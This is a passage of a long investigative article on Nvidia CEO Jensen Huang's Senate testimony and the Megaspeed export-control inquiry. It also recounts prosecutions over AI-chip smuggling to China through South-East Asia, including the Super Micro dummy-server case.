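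The detail most relevant to the chips came out almost in passing, when Huang confirmed that Alice Huang had telephoned him while the authorities in Singapore were holding her. He said she wondered why they were holding her when she had answered all their questions. He would have learned from such a call that a foreign government was investigating someone at one of his customers. Van Hollen used the call to show how close the two were and did not ask when it took place. If it came before Huang's 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion, it would count heavily against him.

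Huang denied ever giving her confidential information. He also said the US government had never given him a defensive briefing, in which intelligence officers warn people that a foreign service may be targeting them. If that is right, officials who suspected her did not warn him.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether Huang had misled Nvidia's directors. Huang replied that he "did not volunteer" the affairs to the directors or the company, and that the board had not asked him directly until recently. He admitted staying silent but did not admit giving a false answer. His silence still matters for export compliance, because a chief executive in a relationship with a customer's executive has a conflict of interest, and directors who do not know about it cannot keep him out of decisions about that customer.

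Ricketts called for the committee to subpoena the directors over what they knew about the relationships and about how Huang left and came back. The directors are the obvious people to ask because Huang can testify to what he told them but not to what they heard from anyone else.

### The ballroom and the president

Democrats argued that the government had treated Nvidia leniently because Huang had courted President Trump. Warren listed $1 million for Trump's inauguration, another million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, and a $25 million pledge from Nvidia towards the new White House ballroom. In return, she said, Huang got a seat on Air Force One to China and the president's help in getting his job back. She added that Trump apparently owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. She called this "a huge corruption scandal" as well as a national security one.

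Van Hollen asked whether Huang denied the dinner, its reported price of $1 million a head or the ballroom donation. Huang denied only that he had paid for the dinner, saying that Trump had invited him after hearing that Huang was in Florida to collect an award. Asked about the inauguration, he said, "I believe we did, but I didn't pay $1 million for dinner, sir."

The $25 million was by far the largest sum, and Huang neither disputed nor explained it. Warren called it a pledge and Van Hollen called it a donation, so it is unclear how much Nvidia has paid. Huang's denial about the dinner was also in the first person, so it does not rule out that Nvidia paid, although his account of a last-minute invitation suggests that nobody did.

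Van Hollen said a "cozy, back scratching relationship" with the president had compromised national security. The payments and the favours do not prove a bargain, since Trump had other reasons to help Nvidia, including the stock market, and many companies give to inaugurations. But the administration decides whether Nvidia may sell to China and how hard to investigate it, so a gift this large from the company is a problem even if nobody asked for anything in return.

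While Huang was still testifying, Trump posted that the federal investigation into Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). If it found nothing important, he wrote, Huang should be free to continue his work. The post gave his critics more to object to, because a president who publicly says how long an inquiry should last and what should happen to its subject puts pressure on the people conducting it. A White House spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American companies and not to "Chinese shell companies".

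### Huang's defence

Huang answered mainly that the supply chain is complex and that Nvidia complies with the law. He said the export rules are also "extremely complex" and that every company along the chain has to follow them.

Much of this is persuasive. No manufacturer controls its goods after several resales, and most export law depends on what a seller knew or should have known, not on where the goods ended up. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed before the Commerce Department blacklisted it, so any senator who asks why Nvidia supplied the company for so long should also ask why the department didn't act sooner. Huang could also point to new compliance posts and to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, though he conceded that some customers and countries might refuse the software.

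Complexity works best as a defence when Nvidia has never dealt with the seller, but Nvidia's staff inspected Megaspeed's data centres, and Huang knew one of Megaspeed's executives very well. The defence does not explain what Nvidia did with the information it already had.

After the hearing, Nvidia said in a statement to CNBC, which Mollman and Feldman quote, that the testimony had shown its "broad commitment to partner with government". Nvidia also claimed that Huang had made its compliance clear. He had certainly asserted it, but the company's lawyers could make that case better, with records to support it.

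### The senators' verdicts

Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, told Huang that his judgment, trustworthiness and truthfulness were in "serious doubt". According to MPR News, she said she could not tell "whether it is willful blindness or just plain incompetence" that kept him from knowing what went on in his company. Willful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding finding out.

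She had identified the weakness in Huang's defence that he did not know. The more he said he had not seen, the less fit he appeared to run a company on which national security depends. Incompetence would be less damaging than deliberate ignorance, and the chief compliance officer Nvidia is looking for might help to remedy it. New staff would do little good if the people at the top preferred not to hear from them. The hearing did not settle whether Huang was incompetent or deliberately ignorant, because that depends on what Nvidia's employees reported to him and how he responded.

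Ricketts was blunter, telling Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," according to Mollman and Feldman. Bahney (2026), in *GOP Senator Flat Out Tells Jensen Huang ‘I Don’t Believe a Word’*, quotes the sentence without "single". Ricketts had already said on Fox News the Sunday before the hearing that Huang had "no credibility" and that Nvidia should have fired him, as Mollman (2026) reported in *GOP senator set to grill Nvidia CEO*.

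Jim Banks of Indiana waited until after the testimony to tell CNN that there was a "good chance" Huang had lied, and he mentioned "inconsistencies" in what Huang had said. Like Ricketts, Banks has an export-control bill to pass, which would be easier if Nvidia were discredited. But the Republicans' disbelief is more telling than Warren's because they also had a strong reason to go easy on Huang, since their own president had helped to bring him back.

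An inconsistency is not necessarily a lie, and the statements behind the most glaring one were not both made under oath. In October, before he was under oath, Huang made the claim about counting every chip. Under oath, he told Van Hollen that Nvidia's site visits had turned up no evidence against Megaspeed. Unlike most of his answers, which were about what he believed, this one was about what his company found, so the inspectors' own reports could prove it wrong.

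## What is known about Megaspeed, the customer at the centre of the hearing?

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys servers containing Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents out the computing power, mostly to Chinese customers. Within about two years it became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. US officials suspect that it sent some of the chips on to China. Nobody has published proof of this, and no charges were public at the start of December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

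### From a gaming company to an Nvidia partner

The New York Times published the first detailed account of Megaspeed, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in 2025. Its reporters visited sites in four countries and searched shipping records. They found that Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split Megaspeed off in 2023.

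A Bloomberg investigation in December 2025, summarised in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), traced the ownership further. 7Road sold the Singapore business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, who also goes by Alice Huang. In November 2023 her company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. At the end of 2023 it had $5.7 million in cash.

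The change of owner mattered because, as The New York Times pointed out, Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed's parent company was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. That seems to be formally correct, but it does not establish who controlled the firm. The shell company's address led reporters to an accounting firm where nobody knew how to reach Tan. A manager at Megaspeed's nearly empty Singapore office said that most of its directors were based in China and seldom visited. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, traced the address of Monster Investment, another company name linked to Tan, to a co-working space that had no record of it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that analyses trade and company records, said only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may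 have ties" to China.

It is also unclear who ran the company. Alice Huang was managing director for the first eight months, until Megaspeed removed her from that role in its corporate filings. But when US agents visited in June 2025, they interviewed her as chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Bloomberg gave that title to Tan. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out. But Nvidia's chief executive and two of his senior colleagues met her in 2025 to discuss an investigation into her, so the company did not treat her as a minor figure.

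### What Megaspeed bought

Most of the hardware that journalists have traced went to SpeedMatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in early 2024. Its registered address was a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign outside. The New York Times counted more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to SpeedMatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. One of the earliest, on 27 June 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips, which BIS had placed under export controls eight months earlier.

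The seller in most cases was Aivres Systems, a server maker in San Jose, California. The business-data firm WireScreen identifies it as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military. Nvidia could not supply Inspur without a licence, but legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy freely because it was an American company. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

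Bloomberg's total is higher because it covers a longer period and includes Indonesian as well as Malaysian customs data. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

Reuters published a third and much larger figure, $13.3 billion, on 1 December 2026, after reviewing internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne carried the report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. The total includes deposits, loans and leases, and some entries overlap, so it greatly overstates what Megaspeed spent on chips. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion is a better estimate of the value of the hardware that arrived.

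The Reuters records are more useful for the individual orders. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest that SpeedMatrix placed with Aivres:

| Hardware | Units | Price | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 Blackwell modules, July 2025 | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
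| H100 servers, separate order | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
| H200 servers, separate order | 818 | about $199 million | $243,000 |

Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres filled. If each server held the usual eight chips, the H100 and H200 orders total about 52,000 chips, which is consistent with Bloomberg's finding that more than half of the 136,000 were Blackwells. The GB300 modules cost $3.2 million each, so they are probably complete racks of 72 chips, which would total nearly 18,000 chips.

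Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's findings. The AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed worldwide licensing, was due to take effect that day, so any cloud firm in the region had a lawful reason to buy before then. Those purchases, more than half of the $4.6 billion total, exceed the full year of shipments to SpeedMatrix that the New York Times found in Malaysian records. Either those records were incomplete or a lot of the hardware went to Indonesia.

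### Alibaba's deposits

The New York Times could not find out where Megaspeed, which had so little cash, got billions of dollars for chips. The records that Reuters obtained suggest that much of the money came from Alibaba. They repeatedly list Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a customer for computing power. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both under an agreement that runs until March 2028.

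Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per system, close to what SpeedMatrix agreed to pay Aivres for a GB300 module. Alibaba therefore seems to have deposited roughly the full price of the machines before using them, which is more than a tenant normally does. Another agreement with Apex covers 2,248 modules, exactly the number of H200 servers in one of SpeedMatrix's orders. Megaspeed was probably buying at least some of its hardware specifically for Alibaba, though the matches could be coincidence.

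Renting chips abroad is different from smuggling them, and until November 2026 a Chinese company could often do it lawfully, although a cloud firm could break the rules by buying chips on a Chinese company's behalf. Reuters found no sign in the records that hardware had reached China, and could not tell who finally used the computing power. If Alibaba was renting on this scale, Megaspeed had a reason to import tens of thousands of chips and keep them in Malaysia.

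A person close to Nvidia's compliance division told the New York Times that the company had originally seen Megaspeed as a Singaporean newcomer that would compete with American cloud companies. That view is weakened by the fact that Megaspeed relied on Alibaba's money to buy machines for Alibaba's use, which hardly made it an independent competitor, whoever owned its shares.

The Commerce Department blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 over possible diversion. Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex and says its subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

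### What the inspectors saw

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in southern Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Officials regard this as a warning sign, because a smuggler can show unopened stock to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that US officials then shared their concerns with Nvidia and the governments of Singapore and Malaysia. The US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reported that Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, has since testified that US authorities asked for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024. BIS made a much broader request in May 2025.

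Nvidia sent its own inspectors several times. In October 2025 it told the New York Times that a visit that week had found no evidence of diversion, and described Megaspeed as "running a small commercial cloud". The word "small" is odd because Megaspeed had been Nvidia's largest customer in the region, though its orders had dried up by then.

Two months later Bloomberg reported what Nvidia had told US officials about the inventory. According to a summary of the report by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000, most of them more than six months earlier. An Nvidia official said inspectors had also visited separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

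Storing that many chips is expensive because they lose value whenever Nvidia releases a faster generation, but Megaspeed may have bought them before it had anywhere to run them. The Reuters records include a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, dated May 2025, and a proposed deal that August for another 100 megawatts, to be ready during 2026. A firm that rushed to beat the May deadline could easily have filled its warehouses before its data centres were finished, but a firm collecting stock to send to China would also have had full warehouses. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have had to open the boxes, record what was in them and come back later to check whether it was still there.

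Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that the company's team had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale diversion, or diversion after a visit, according to the interview transcript quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). His testimony is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, or with Nvidia's assurance to Bloomberg that all of them were accounted for. Inspectors might have reached the right total by counting labelled boxes, but they would then have been relying on the labels to be accurate.

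Teter also said that inspectors at a site in Malaysia had reported that Megaspeed told them they could not open crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection there. Huang told the Senate hearing that Megaspeed seemed not to want inspectors to see everything, but he did not mention this explanation, which may have been true. The Malaysian government could settle the matter by saying whether it was inspecting the site at the time.

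### The raid in Indonesia

Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026, after the FBI asked for help tracing the chips. Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports this in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, citing a senior Indonesian official who spoke anonymously. The officers found server racks that appeared unused and still packed, but no GPUs.

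How much this means depends on where the police looked, which is unclear. The subsidiary shares an office in a Jakarta tower with another data-centre company and rents space in an industrial estate east of the city. Nobody would expect to find thousands of chips in a shared office. Their absence from the data centre would be more suspicious, because the Reuters records include an Indonesian project for Apex with 625 systems, worth about $340 million. Even then, the hardware could have been in Malaysia, or Aivres might never have delivered it.

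The official's allegations went beyond the findings of the raid. He said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. This is the most direct public claim that Megaspeed's chips reached China, but it comes from one unnamed person relaying what investigators believe, and the Indonesian police declined to comment on it.

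The claim about private jets is hard to believe at that scale. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so moving thousands of them would have taken many flights, unless the smugglers removed the chips first. The claim about Indonesia is more plausible. The largest known orders were for the Malaysian subsidiary, but the gap between the two sets of import figures is big enough that a lot of hardware could be in Indonesia.

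The Straits Times has also carried a report that a site in China tied to Alice Huang uses Blackwell technology. If that is correct, somebody got restricted hardware into the country, but investigators would still have to match those machines to the ones Megaspeed imported, perhaps by serial number.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). It added that it had never "cleared" either SpeedMatrix or its parent, Megaspeed. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) said the ministry did not explain what it had not cleared them of. In December 2025, the ministry had said there was no clear evidence of violations.

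Malaysian customs may be better placed than Nvidia to trace the hardware, because Malaysia announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting or transferring Nvidia chips would need a permit. If SpeedMatrix lawfully shipped chips abroad after that, officials should have the paperwork. If it has no permits and the chips are missing, it will have to explain where they went. Permit records won't help much in tracing chips that left before July 2025.

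Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law, according to a CNBC story reprinted by Newsio. They did not say which laws. In a separate case earlier that year, they had arrested nine people over misleading claims about where servers were going, so they may be examining what Megaspeed told its suppliers. The police also detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel. By December 2025 they had released her and she was assisting investigators, according to Crypto News Navigator.

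Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. It says it is based in Singapore and complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. After Bloomberg's investigation, it issued a statement denying any part in illegal deliveries to China. Its Singaporean director has since said it hired a US law firm to review its compliance, The Straits Times reported. The company has given little detail to support its denial. In December 2025, it referred further questions from Bloomberg to Nvidia, which, according to Teter, had already stopped selling to it.

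### When did Nvidia stop selling?

Accounts of when Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed differ by four months. The US Departments of Commerce and Justice, which are investigating Megaspeed, said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that Nvidia put it on its no-sale list in June 2025, a month after BIS had asked for sales records. NPR also gives June. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, told House investigators that he directed the block in October 2025 and that it also covered SpeedMatrix.

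The Select Committee on the CCP released the transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December with *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). In the passages Inquisitr quotes, Teter said he acted when he heard about the crates, and that Nvidia had not given the government the June date. He suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". He was "certain" about the October block but said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October", which leaves open an earlier one.

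Nvidia more likely cut Megaspeed off in October than in June. Teter gave the order himself and connects it with a particular event. Nvidia's public statements also suggest October. When the New York Times asked in October 2025 why Megaspeed's orders had stopped, Nvidia offered no explanation. If it had cut the firm off in June, saying so would have made it look careful. It may have kept quiet for legal reasons, but it told the newspaper that week that its inspectors had found nothing wrong.

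If Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June, it responded promptly to the request for records. If it waited until October, Megaspeed was free to buy for about four months after BIS agents and Singaporean officers had inspected the firm and questioned Alice Huang. The later date is slightly better for Jensen Huang, though, because his 2025 denial of any evidence of diversion is then more likely to have come before Nvidia dropped Megaspeed.

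If Teter is right, Nvidia's assurance to Bloomberg in December 2025 looks worse. The company would have blocked Megaspeed because inspectors could not open crates, then said publicly two months later that every chip was accounted for. The inspectors may have gone back and opened the crates, but Nvidia has not shown that they did.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the 2025 block, as Stanciuc reported. That is close to the $804 million that SpeedMatrix agreed to pay Aivres for GB300 modules in July 2025, so it may be mostly the same order. If the block dates from June, Megaspeed placed that order a month later through one of Nvidia's own server makers. If it dates from October, the order came before the block and only the deliveries came after. Bloomberg recorded another batch of Blackwells in November 2025, after both possible dates.

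The no-sale list may have been weak because Megaspeed bought mainly from Aivres, a server maker. A ban on direct sales would not stop a server maker from passing on chips it already had, particularly if nobody had told it about the ban. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about a sales block, though he may have meant a wider block on Alice Huang's network that Nvidia imposed in November 2026.

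### Who told Huang?

On 1 December Huang testified under oath that he had learned of the block only afterwards, "quite a bit later, in fact". Teter, also under oath, testified the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and said, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it."

Huang told the committees that Megaspeed was a small customer by then and that nobody at Nvidia knew about his relationship with Alice Huang, so the relationship could not have influenced whether anyone informed him. The claim that Megaspeed was a small customer has some support, because it had placed no orders for months. But Morgan Stanley had projected that it would buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's fastest computers over the following year. In the same month as the block that Teter describes, the New York Times published a long investigation of Megaspeed, with photographs of Huang beside Alice Huang.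 It is hard to believe that nobody mentioned to him in those weeks that Nvidia had just cut Megaspeed off.

Both men could be giving honest accounts if someone lower down blocked the firm in June and Teter went to Huang only in October. Huang would then have learned of the June block months later, but of Teter's decision immediately. This would also explain the government's date. However, neither man has described events that way, and a faulty memory is a simpler explanation. Huang testified that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details.

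The change history of the no-sale list should establish the date. Messages between the two men could show what Huang knew, but he may have kept few of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's guide to the transcript of his interview lists a passage in which he says he routinely deletes messages.

### Alice Huang and the approach to BIS

Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang matters to the Megaspeed case mainly because of what Nvidia did for the firm in 2025.

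Some time that year, he met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation into her. Two senior Nvidia executives also attended: Jay Puri, who runs its worldwide field operations, and Raymond Teh. Teter, who was not there, learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He spoke to a Megaspeed lawyer and to Alice Huang, probably within days.

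Shortly afterwards, Teter raised Nvidia's "strange issue" with Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement officials responsible. Teter asked them about the investigation and, by his account, they replied that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reports that he contacted investigators in August 2025 and told them he had Kessler's permission. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Whether Teter's approach affected the investigation is also disputed.

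A seller has good reason to ask the government whether a customer is smuggling its goods, since it may need to stop supplying that customer. Teter's questions to BIS in August fit that purpose if he blocked Megaspeed only in October. If Nvidia had already blocked it in June, the company had less commercial reason to ask. A suspect would also want to know what investigators had found, and Teter had just spoken to the suspect and her company's lawyer. He could have asked BIS the same questions whether he wanted the answers for Nvidia or for her.

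The affair makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. House members asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, and he answered that one "must consider the possibility". *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, told CNN he believed Teter had not known about the affair. If so, Teter went to BIS without knowing that his chief executive had a personal interest in the answer. He also believes that Huang withheld information from him. Teter has a reputation to protect, because the compliance department reported to the legal team he led, but his testimony on this point is awkward for him too.

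Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, stayed in touch after Nvidia dropped the company. In May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing during Trump's visit to China, she asked for a job in government affairs at Nvidia. Greg Meeks, one of the Democrats who took part in the interviews, said that Jensen Huang told Teter about the request and, as Meeks recalled it, Teter urged him to refuse. She did not get the job. Megaspeed had by then been under American investigation for about two years, which would have made her an odd choice for a job dealing with governments.

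US officials allege that she worked for Chinese intelligence, but news organisations differ in how firmly they report the allegation. Paoletto wrote that intelligence officials had flagged her as a potential asset of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency. CBS News described her as a suspect. CNBC reported that US intelligence had concluded she was an asset, which can mean anything from a recruited agent to a useful contact. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government, and China calls the accusations groundless and a smear.

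Jensen Huang says he gave Alice Huang no confidential information and does not believe she was a spy. She did not respond when the New York Times asked her about Megaspeed in 2025, before the spying allegation became public. The allegation, even if true, would not prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips, because an intelligence service might have been more interested in her access to Nvidia's chief executive than in her company's servers.

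## How do restricted chips reach China?

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed's chips reached China, but prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan say that servers from other suppliers did. Most of this hardware travelled by transshipment, meaning it passed through a third country on the way to China. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, finds the same three steps in each American case he reviews. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names an end user that never takes delivery, and a broker in South-East Asia sends the shipment on to China.

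In all four of those cases, someone bought the chips legally from an American supplier before the alleged crime took place. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. The prosecutors' accounts below are allegations, except for what those two admitted.

### False end users

A company in California can usually buy restricted servers from an American supplier without an export licence, because the servers have not left the country. When it ships them abroad, it has to declare who will use them and where, and smugglers lie in that declaration.

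Federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a reseller near Los Angeles called EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026 and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that named permissible end users and destinations. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million.

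Those payments were probably the best chance to catch the scheme. Shipping companies move other people's goods and seldom run data centres, so a bank could reasonably have asked why two of them were paying for AI servers. EarthMade's suppliers had less chance of catching it, since they were selling to a Californian reseller and may never have seen where its money came from.

An FBI official, Roman Rozhavsky, said Lui had sold the servers to "the Chinese government". The other officials who commented said only that the servers went to China. A sale to the state would be more serious, since the controls have mainly military aims. But prosecutors don't need to prove one, because sending the servers to any Chinese buyer without a licence would have been illegal.

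Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, listed several earlier prosecutions for the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Alperovitch chairs a Washington policy group, Silverado Policy Accelerator, and wants much tighter controls. The smaller US cases look like this:

| Case | Hardware and alleged route | Reported payments | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips, through Malaysia and Thailand | Nearly $4 million from China | Charges against four people |
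| "Operation Gatekeeper", Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or meant for export by a network in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong | More than $50 million from China | Probably a guilty plea by the main figure; charges against two others |
| California supplier, March 2026 | Chips worth millions of dollars, to go through Thailand | Not known | Charges against three people |
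| EarthMade, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers, through Malaysia and Singapore | More than $176 million from Malaysian shipping firms | Charges against Lui |

The main figure in the Texas case is a businessman. Alperovitch describes the businessman's exports as fact but calls the conduct in the other smuggling cases alleged, which suggests the businessman entered one of the two guilty pleas that Faisal counts. The words "exported or attempted to export" mean that some of the $160 million worth of chips may never have left the United States.

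In the Florida case, the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the defendants as two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. They allegedly sought 400 AI chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa front company whose name suggested a real estate business.

The US Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* that the three defendants in the March 2026 case, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, sought chips from a California hardware company. Faisal's review appears to omit this case, since the defendants in the other three cases and the Super Micro case already add up to his total of eleven.

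### The Super Micro case

The largest American prosecution involves people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office. They also charged Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they describe as a broker and "fixer".

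The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The charges do not identify Company-1 as Megaspeed, which bought mainly from a different server maker, Aivres.

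Prosecutors say that the defendants diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China, from sales made between late April and mid-May 2025. This is the only amount they have given for diversion. Many reports put it at $2.5 billion, but that is what Company-1 paid Super Micro for servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors have not said that all of those servers went to China. Faisal also seems to have used the lower figure, because his total of $974 million for four cases adds up only if about $510 million of it comes from the Super Micro case.

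The true amount is probably higher than $510 million, since that covers only about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly ran for two years. Prosecutors also say that "massive quantities" of servers reached China, and that the group set up thousands of dummies to stand in for machines it had already shipped. (An FBI official quoted in the same announcement spoke of "hundreds" of servers, which seems too low. At the $245,000 that Megaspeed's subsidiary agreed to pay for an H100 server, $510 million would buy about 2,000.)

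The $510 million in sales came in the last weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, when Megaspeed was also rushing to buy. Company-1 may have been in a hurry for the same reason, because smuggling servers through South-East Asia still requires getting them there first.

### How the audits failed

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

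Comparing a customer's orders with its data-centre space is a good test, because a firm that buys far more servers than it can run is either planning to expand or sending them elsewhere. But the auditors seem to have relied on documents from the customer, and would have learned more by asking the landlord or the electricity company.

When auditors inspected the servers in August 2025, the group allegedly showed them non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. It used some of the replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to the replicas and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun is also accused of making false statements to the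 Commerce Department's officer during the inspection.

An inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers could have missed the dummies. Switching on a few machines of the inspector's choosing would have exposed them. Nobody has accused Megaspeed of using dummies, but Nvidia's counts there have the same weakness if its inspectors did not test what was in the boxes.

### Where the case stands

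Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States. He did so under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea is the strongest public evidence that the scheme existed, because he had to admit his own part in it. It does not prove the case against the other two or show how many servers reached China.

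Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Patel also thinks Sun may testify for the prosecution, which is plausible given the deal and the long wait for his sentence, but neither side has said so.

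Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said in March that the accused had deceived the company too, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president and a director until he left the board.

### Servers declared as installed in Taiwan

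Prosecutors in Taiwan say the diversion began before the servers left the island. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in the port city of Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its Blackwell chips. The nine include an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees.

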